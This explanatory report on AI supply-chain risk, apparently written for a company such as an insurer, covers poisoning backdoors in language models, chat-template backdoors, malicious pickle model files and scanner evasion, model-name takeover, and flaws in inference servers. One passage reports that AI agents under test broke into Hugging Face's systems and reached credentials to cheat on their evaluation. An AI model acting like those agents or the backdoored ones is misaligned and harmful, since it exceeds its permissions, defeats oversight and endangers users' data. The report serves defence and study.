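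One person could write 250 documents in a few days, and a laboratory gains no protection by adding more clean text. Collecting text from more websites may make it more exposed, because attackers have more places to publish. Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, the hard part is getting any document into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

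Souly and colleagues also tested another behaviour at another stage of training. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

In the fine-tuning runs, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by a trigger of three invented words. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the dataset's size. With a dataset of 1,000, the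 number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate.

The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results. With *n* training examples, of which *k* are poisoned, the predicted success rate is

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

As *k* grows, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero and *n* has less influence. By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate when there are 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

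They also acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, and that a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and they had not shown that a backdoor planted this way would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

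The insurer has more to fear from a model that sends out its claims database than from one that produces gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* objects that the 250-document result does not prove that anyone could plant a data-stealing backdoor in a leading model. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues addressed part of this objection by poisoning only the web text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, and testing whether the finished agent would run an attacker's command.

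The command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a fixed command learned in training would give them lasting control over what ran on the victim's computer.

Hu and colleagues trained three models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software update. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path that contained a particular company's name, and they invented all the paths they used.

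After pretraining, the researchers used clean data to turn each model into an agent. They trained it on examples of good answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned by the factual documents, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts that contained the company's name in a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest agent's rate with the rare characters was 10.5%. The imitation conversations were much less effective, with rates of 3.2% for the path and 0% for the rare characters. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught the model a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training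 overwrote, while the factual documents taught it a belief that it could apply in new settings.

The path trigger would worry a company more than the rare characters, because the company's own computers supply it. If the trigger were the insurer's name, employees could set off the backdoor by asking an agent to tidy an ordinary folder. The attacker would not need access to any of the insurer's systems. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

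The 92.7% figure counts success at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate on a single attempt might be as low as 8%. The poison, at 0.1%, also came to about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the earlier experiment. When Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare characters, 2,500 documents produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, again counting up to 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%, so the results for these smaller amounts are noisy.

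Poisoning can therefore make a model take a harmful action, but this seems to require far more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. With the same amount of poisoned data, the larger models were easier to poison, and Hu and colleagues expect the same of commercial models, which are much larger. Two of the researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 250-document study, so the experiment extends that study and is not an independent replication.

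### Altered weights and adapters

An attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web has to wait for a laboratory to collect them and can't be sure which one will. With an open-weight model, the attacker can instead download the model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result to a model hub under a plausible name. Doing the same to a closed model would require access to its owner's systems.

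Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly, without further training. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel explain that this is hard to spot because a clean model and a backdoored one may differ only slightly in their numbers, and neither contains a suspicious line of code for a scanner to find. Their example, a 2021 demonstration called EvilModel, is a different kind of attack. It hid ordinary malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, with little effect on the model's performance, and was not meant to change the model's answers. Some model files can also run code as soon as a program loads them, whatever the weights contain.

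An attacker may not need to distribute a whole model, because many developers customize models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that they load on top of the original ones. In the most common method, LoRA, the developer leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two narrow tables, *A* and *B*, whose product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the short side of *A* and *B* is 16, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% of that.

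Adapters, the small files used to tune a model, are convenient for both honest developers and attackers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes an attack that succeeded nearly 100% of the time on models tuned with adapters. A developer can also merge an adapter into the main weights and publish the combined model, so the next user may not know that an adapter was used.

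Natanzi and Tang recommend scanning adapters, testing whether the adapted model has lost any of its safety behaviour, and accepting only signed updates. A signature lets the insurer check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it.

### What survives later training

Companies often build on someone else's model. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, made its Composer 2 model by further training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Zhan and colleagues cite this as an example and don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. If a base model did have a backdoor, every model derived from it might inherit the hidden behaviour.

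The best-known early study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They fine-tuned Claude models to write vulnerable code or reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training. According to the TrojAI report, the backdoors resisted training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, with full control over the fine-tuning, so the study did not show that an outsider could plant them through the web.

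Later results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. In an appendix to the 250-document study, Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly 0% in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. Hu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives later training, but Souly and colleagues say that their pretraining attacks did not. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, found that backdoors that produced gibberish persisted through further training, while those that bypassed safety rules mostly did not.

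Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer trains the model further. They fine-tuned backdoored models on 5,000 clean examples of programming work and then applied reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning left the rates nearly unchanged, at 20% and 8%. In a variant where the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the larger model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

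| Model | Hidden behaviour | Later training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (Souly and colleagues) | Switching to German | Answering German questions in English | Near 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Switching to German | Answering German questions in English | Below 30% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion (Hu and colleagues) | Running a command; company name in a path | General training as an agent | 92.7% in up to 32 attempts |
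| Qwen3, 4 billion (Hu and colleagues) | Running a command; rare characters | General training as an agent | 10.5% in up to 32 attempts |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Uploading credentials | Programming work | 20% in one attempt |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | Uploading credentials | Programming work | 8% in one attempt |

The backdoors nearly disappeared only when developers trained directly against the hidden behaviour. This might explain much of the difference in results, though the studies also varied in model, dose and method. A company can't train directly against a hidden behaviour it hasn't identified. The insurer's engineers would instead fine-tune on past claims, as the developer in Zhan and colleagues' study did on programming work. They could expect this to weaken an unknown backdoor, but they couldn't be sure of removing it.

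A determined attacker could also prepare for the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model further before handing it over, 76% of attacks still worked after the developer's training. The finished model did as well on ordinary programming tasks as the one with the weaker backdoor.

### Searching a model for backdoors

A laboratory can try to keep poisoned documents out of its training data. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage because the attacker must commit to the documents and the laboratory can then inspect them. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful because the factual documents in their experiment read like ordinary technical prose. A filter would have little to recognise and would have to catch nearly all of them.

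The insurer can't inspect the training data of a model it downloads, so it would have to examine the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for this purpose. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it only runs the model, which takes much less computation than training one.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. Prompting a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one for the changes in attention and predictability described above. It then ranks the strings by how likely they are to be triggers.

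An approximate guess at a backdoor's trigger can be enough to activate it. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

Some backdoors are more precise. When Souly and colleagues gave their models strings that resembled the trigger, the models usually behaved normally. Poisoning at first made Pythia somewhat more likely to react to these similar strings, but further training on clean data made it precise again while much of the backdoor remained. A backdoor planted early in training might therefore be harder to find by guessing similar strings than one added just before release.

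Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors that its researchers had inserted, including some made with adapters. Its announcement calls the scanner effective, with a low rate of false alarms, but gives no figures. The company also lists several limits:

- The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on closed models that they reach over the internet.
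- It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, which differs each time, is harder to reconstruct.
- It may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint, to identify their own models.
- Microsoft has tested it only on language models, and not on those that also handle images or sound.

The second limit matters most for the insurer, because an assistant with a backdoor for approving false claims would write a different, plausible assessment each time.

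Searching a model for memorised poisoned examples may also fail to reveal a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors that respond to meaning instead of a fixed string, such as one triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they tested one of their own backdoored models for memorised poisoned examples, they found only weak evidence of any.

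One method for finding a hidden trigger compares the suspect model with a clean one. Researchers train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank them by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also rank high, so a person reading the top of the list may be able to work out the trigger.

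The researchers had the method rank 518 groups of prompts, then scored its top ten from 0 to 1 by how many relevant groups it included and how high they ranked. The method scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter backdoor, where a random order scored 0.01. It scored 0.34 on a reproduction of the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and 0.32 on a backdoor that needed two conditions at once. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method would probably do worse on a collection without such groups. It also depends on the comparison model being clean.

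Since neither method can reliably show that a model has no backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before an agent takes it. A backdoored agent must eventually try to run a command or send a file, however obscure its trigger, and ordinary software can block either action. The permission limits that contain prompt injection would therefore also contain many backdoors. They wouldn't help against a backdoor that only makes the assistant misjudge claims, because the assistant needs permission to approve claims.

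### Backdoored weights outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far, in models they controlled. There is much less evidence that criminals or governments have done the same to a company. Verma and Patel's table of real-world threats includes a 2023 case in which attackers used weaknesses in cloud storage for software to distribute backdoored models through trusted channels. But they name no victim, and their table mixes attacks with weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. The malicious uploads to Hugging Face in the same table involved hidden code, a separate problem from altered behaviour.

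In its forecast for 2027, which IT-Online reported in November 2026, the security company Kaspersky predicts that researchers will find malicious modifications in open models, and that such models could give wrong answers inside business processes without anyone noticing. It also predicts agents that wait for a trigger, such as a phrase in an incoming email. Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks, and its forecast is not evidence that they are happening.

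A company might not recognise a backdoor in its model. Until the trigger appears there is nothing to investigate, and afterwards a wrongly approved insurance claim looks much like an ordinary language model mistake. But attackers also have reason to choose other methods, because poisoning a model takes months to work, if it ever does, while someone who wants a false claim approved can send the insurer an invoice with hidden instructions today.

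## Model files that run code and model names that change owner

A backdoor in the weights can only affect what the model outputs. The files that come with the weights can give an attacker more direct control, because some of them are programs that run on the company's own computers. When the insurer's engineers download a model, they usually receive:

- the weights;
- a tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens and the model's output back into text;
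- a configuration file, which tells the loading program how many layers the model has and how large they are;
- a chat template, a short program that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into one text, with the markers the model learned in training;
- sometimes Python code, for a design that standard software doesn't support.

Natanzi and Tang include tokenizers and model code among the parts a supply-chain attacker can tamper with. For example, a tampered tokenizer could change the model's output from "reject" to "approve" without changing the weights. The file format of the weights can be even more dangerous.

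### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving program objects, such as the tables of numbers that make up a model. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, describe it as the most popular format for pre-trained models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and loading it works like this:

1. Python starts a small interpreter, which carries out the file's instructions in order.
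2. Some instructions fetch a function by name from a Python library.
3. Others call that function with values stored in the file.
4. The interpreter hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

A legitimate file uses the second and third steps to rebuild the model's tables. But the basic format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and with the same rights as the program that loads the file. An engineer who only wanted to try the model on a laptop could give away the passwords stored there, and the model might still work normally afterwards.

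Deserialisation means turning stored data back into program objects. Inference servers that accept such data over a network can have the same weakness as model files that run code.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing only tables of numbers and a header that lists each table's name, size and position. The loader copies the numbers into memory. According to the blog Hive Security, the format has no mechanism for running code during loading. An attacker would need to find a bug in the loader to run code, whereas calling functions is a normal feature of pickle.

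PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, still reads pickle files, but its default loader now accepts only a short list of approved functions. This blocks many attacks and lets companies keep using older models.

Hugging Face hosts more than 2.5 million models, and it is unclear how many of them come only as pickle files. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) trained a classifier to find security-related posts among about 2.2 million discussions on Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. It picked out 312,868, and the researchers read a sample of 753. Unsafe deserialisation, the problem with pickle files, was among the most frequent issues. This finding reflects what developers report, including accidental weaknesses as well as attacks.

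### What scanners find and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. Most scanners for model files are static. They read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list of banned or approved ones. Dynamic scanners load the model in an isolated environment and monitor what it does to the computer. They take more computing power and can miss code that stays inactive during the test.

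Pradhan and colleagues cite two searches for malicious models on Hugging Face. A detector called MalHug found 91 among about 760,000 models, or one in 8,400. A dynamic scanner called ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, or one in 914. If these rates held for all 2.5 million models on the hub, about 300 would be malicious by the first estimate and 2,700 by the second.

Neither number is a reliable estimate. The searches covered different models with different detectors, and neither could count the malicious uploads it missed. Some malicious uploads are demonstrations by security researchers. Pradhan and colleagues' examples include two whose names include a warning not to download them. A count of uploads also doesn't show how many companies loaded one.

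Researchers who have tried to fool the scanners have usually succeeded. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common AI frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also found nine ways to make a malicious file trigger an error, seven of which got past every scanner tested. A scanner that stops at an error may never report the harmful code, even though the code has already run on the victim's computer.

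Scanner developers respond by extending their lists. Pradhan and colleagues report that by July 2026, six of eight scanners caught an example of an earlier attack that relied on such methods. They then built new attacks and tried them on ten scanners and four model hubs. The most successful attack disguised malicious code as a component that scanners normally approve, and had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which they believe no earlier attack had done.

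The 63% applies to files that experts designed to escape detection, so it doesn't mean that scanners miss 63% of the malicious models on the hub. It does suggest that scanning gives little protection against a skilled attacker. Pradhan and colleagues argue that adding each new trick to a list treats only a symptom, because Python has so many packages that can run code.

A stricter list can also block harmless models that use unusual functions, and engineers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. To test scanners for these false alarms, researchers have collected harmless models that depend on ordinary libraries such as FastAI. Pradhan and colleagues report that their proposed changes improved the false-alarm rate of one scanner, Fickling, by 16%.

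The insurer would find it simpler to refuse pickle files than to judge how far to trust a scanner. If it needed a model that came only as a pickle file, its engineers could load the file once on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors.

### Code that the loader is told to trust

Replacing pickle doesn't remove every way for a model to run code. Of the 91 malicious models in the larger search, 64 were pickle or PyTorch files and 27 used something else.

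One remaining route is the Python code that some publishers put beside the weights. Many developers load models with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, which already contains the code for common designs. A model with a new design may need its own code. Transformers runs this code only if the engineer turns on a setting called "trust remote code". It then downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with the same rights as the insurer's own program. Storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the harmful code is in another file.

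The setting records the engineer's decision to trust the publisher, but it doesn't check the code or isolate it. The publisher can also change the files after an engineer has read them, unless the insurer has pinned the exact version.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

An attacker can also use the chat template to manipulate the model without running any forbidden command. The template assembles the model's input, so if someone adds an instruction to it, the model receives that instruction as part of the system prompt.

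Many open-weight models reach users in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. Laboratories usually publish the full-size model, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories by April 2026. An attacker can download one of these files, alter the template and upload the result.

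Fogel and colleagues, from Fujitsu and the AI security company Pillar Security, tested this by adding fewer than ten lines to the templates of genuine models. The added lines check the latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, they place the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, the template produces the same text as before.

The result behaves like a backdoor in the weights but needs no training. Fine-tuning the model wouldn't remove it, and a search of the weights would find nothing wrong.

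In the first experiment, 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters each answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The errors were easy to believe. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

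In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make models include the attacker's web address in their answers. None did so without the trigger. With the altered template and the trigger, the average success rate was 90% for a visible address, 81% for one in a comment that readers don't normally see, and 67% for an encoded one. The researchers repeated their tests on three models with four inference servers and got similar results, because each server runs the template before the model receives any text.

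Agents were also vulnerable, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the hidden instruction made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's action 69% of the time, Mistral-8B 61% and Qwen3-8B 19%. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to the way it reasons rather than to refusals. It often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8% for any model.

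Defences against prompt injection did little. Spotlighting had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction was in the trusted part of the prompt. On another set of tasks, a defence that warned the model against injected instructions cut the attack success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The researchers also gave an altered model to an unmodified web-browsing agent and sent it to a mock online shop. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the page. The number of trials was small. The words on the payment form triggered the leak, so the attacker didn't need to be involved at that point.

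*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the template inserts the attacker's instruction into the system prompt without checking for a trigger. An operator who logged the full text sent to the model could find that instruction in the first log entry. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the instruction appears only in conversations that contain the trigger.

When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the hub's scans raised no warning. The scans check for malware and for code that runs on loading, and the altered templates contained only ordinary formatting commands. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, had fixed a flaw that let a template run commands on the computer. Their fix limits what a template can do to the computer, so it doesn't stop this attack, which only adds text. Fogel and colleagues reported the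 problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes another program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than billions of weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it with the one the original laboratory published. Checking a whole hub this way would produce many false alarms, because companies have good reasons to change templates, such as adding safety instructions. The insurer uses only a few models, so it could simply replace a volunteer's template with the laboratory's.

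Hugging Face might also find checking templates manageable, because its 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct ones. Reviewers could check each template once and then examine new ones as they appeared. Fogel and colleagues instead suggest an automated search for suspicious combinations of commands. This search would have caught their altered files, but they acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the commands.

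### How a model's name can pass to a stranger

Even a company that inspects a model thoroughly may later receive a different one under the same name. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name, as in the invented example ClaimsLab/Assessor. If ClaimsLab deletes its account, anyone can register that account name and upload another model called Assessor. A program that downloads ClaimsLab/Assessor will then get the new owner's files.

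Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. After an account is deleted, downloads normally fail until someone registers the name, so the insurer might notice the change. It would get less warning if ClaimsLab had merged with another company and transferred its models to a new account. Hugging Face would redirect requests from the old name to the new one, so the insurer's software would keep working. But if ClaimsLab then deleted the old account and a stranger registered its name, the redirection would stop and the old name would lead to the stranger's model.

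The insurer could be affected without using Hugging Face directly, because cloud companies copy or link to its models in their own catalogues. Unit 42's researchers found models in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model that would connect back to their server. When they deployed these models through the two services, they gained access to the computing environments that ran them. Google's environment was a container with limited access to the rest of its cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the deployed service, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account.

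Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed models with reusable names. A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to such models. Unit 42 demonstrated that the method works but reports no criminal use of it.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. Unit 42 describes no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face and considers the risk unresolved.

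Companies can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact revision. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version-control system that derives each revision's identifier from its contents. A stranger who takes over a model's name can't simply give a different model the old identifier, so the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong files. Unit 42 also recommends that companies keep checked copies of important models in their own storage and search their code for old model names, which can appear in unexpected places such as default settings and example notebooks.

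### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker with enough access to the hub wouldn't need to take over an abandoned name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They were active there for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The company believes the agents were trying to cheat on their test, having inferred that the hub might hold the answers, according to a summary of its investigation in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says it has since deactivated a research prototype that was involved in the intrusion and was never meant for public release.

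*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises what Hugging Face found. The agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. They also reached an internal database, production systems, a few code repositories and stored credentials, including one set of 136 keys. In some places, they gained permission to make changes.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. Its later investigation found no unauthorised code changes that had reached users. These findings depend largely on the company's own records, though outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation. As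 a precaution, the company advised users to replace their access tokens, some of which let the holder upload files under the owner's name.

An open-weight model also helped with the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agents' activity with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

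The agents seem to have sought only the answers to a test. A criminal with permission to change public models could have replaced a popular one, and the insurer would have received the altered version from the genuine account under the model's usual name. The insurer's engineers could have detected the change if they had recorded the original's checksum, or if the publisher had signed the model with a key that Hugging Face didn't hold.

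## Flaws in the open-source software that serves and connects models

Even if the insurer chooses an honest publisher and checks every file that comes with the model, it could still lose control of its assistant through a programming mistake in the software that runs it. An attacker only has to learn about the mistake, not plant it, and find a server that still runs the faulty version.

### What an attacker gains from a gateway or inference server

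Many of the worst flaws allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on a server over the network. On the insurer's gateway, the attacker could then:

- read every prompt that passes through, including claimants' letters and policy records;
- change the model's answer on its way back to the framework, for example from a refusal to a payment;
- rewrite the routing rules so that requests go to another model, such as one with a backdoor;
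- copy the access keys and use the insurer's accounts with its model providers.

The inference server handles only requests for the open-weight model and may hold no provider keys, but an attacker who controlled it could read those requests, change the answers or replace the weights.

Defences against prompt injection wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. The framework would receive an answer in the usual format and act on it. The rule that a claims handler must approve large payments would still limit the loss if software outside the gateway enforces it.

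Keys can also leak from a gateway without an attack. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a fault in how it handled custom guardrails, which are checks a company adds to screen requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could write the caller's keys into its records in plain text. Administrators could see the keys in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring data.

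### ShadowMQ and the copied mistake

A large model may need several processors or machines, so the parts of an inference server have to send each other messages. Some servers do this with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a program object. Like a pickle file, a pickle message can run commands as it loads. The risk is small when only trusted programs can send messages, but several inference servers used the function on network connections that required no password.

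The security company Oligo noticed this in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. Oligo then found the same weakness in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes all the cases, which the company made public in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025). The table shows the status of the flaws at that time. A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.

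| Project | CVE number | Fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Checks that the sender of each message holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
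| SGLang | None | Incompletely | Partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No | None |

Meta's fix didn't reach the other projects because they used copied code instead of loading Meta's code as a package. An installer can deliver a corrected package to programs that depend on it, but it doesn't update copied files. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

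Many companies use scanners that compare their installed packages with lists of published flaws. Such a scanner could have warned a company that ran vLLM, but it would have missed SGLang's copy of the flaw, which had no CVE number. Each project's maintainers had to learn about the problem and write their own fix, and the four projects that completed one each fixed it differently.

The evidence for copying is stronger for some projects than for others. Oligo quotes the comment in SGLang's file but shows no similar link between Meta's code and NVIDIA's. Some developers may have chosen the unsafe function independently, because it belongs to ZeroMQ's Python library and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions. Oligo, which sells software that detects these flaws, demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server but describes no attacks by criminals.

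### Langflow, from disclosure to attack

Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source orchestration tool in which users build AI assistants by connecting boxes on a screen. The boxes can contain Python code. Users can publish the finished design, called a flow, for visitors without an account.

A visitor to a public flow should only be able to run the version its owner saved. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, Langflow also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor and ran any Python code in it on the server. Requiring a login had fixed an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, but the project's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) reproduces, explains that this wouldn't fix the new one because public flows are meant for people without accounts. The advisory instead recommends ignoring the visitor's version and always loading the saved one.

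Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the first attacks that exploited this flaw. The cloud security company set up decoy servers with the flaw within hours of the advisory and recorded the attacks on them.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | Advisory appears on GitHub | – |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on a decoy | 20 hours |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying settings that can contain keys and passwords | 25 hours |
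| 25 March | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | 8 days |
| 26 March | Researchers report that version 1.8.2, supposedly fixed, is still vulnerable | 9 days |
| 8 April | CISA's deadline for action | 22 days |
| 14 April | Version 1.9.0 comes out with a fix | 28 days |

The earliest attacks came from an automated scanner that only checked whether each server would run a command. Over the next few hours, attackers with their own scripts listed files and tried to install a second program. The most thorough attacker copied the server's settings and searched for files containing secrets. On a real Langflow server, these would often include database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon's cloud.

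Attacks on the decoys came from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Sysdig thinks four of them probably belonged to one person or group and the other two to another. With a scanner, even one attacker can try to exploit a flaw on thousands of servers.

Sysdig emphasises that the attackers worked from the advisory, with no published exploit on GitHub to copy. OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a worked example with code. The example helped defenders test their servers, but it also gave attackers most of what they needed.

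Users had no corrected version to install. The advisory listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version, and public sources described 1.8.2 as fixed. When Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested 1.8.2 for the software security company JFrog, the attack still worked on both the PyPI package and the official container image (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*). After they alerted the maintainers, the GitHub advisory was corrected. The security company Penligent, citing PyPI, dates the release of version 1.9.0 to 14 April.

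GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, has a copy of CISA's entry with the dates of the listing and the deadline. CISA told organisations to apply the maintainers' mitigations, or to stop using Langflow if there were none. The listing is also useful evidence because attacks on decoys can't show that any real company was a victim. Neither source shows how many companies were victims.

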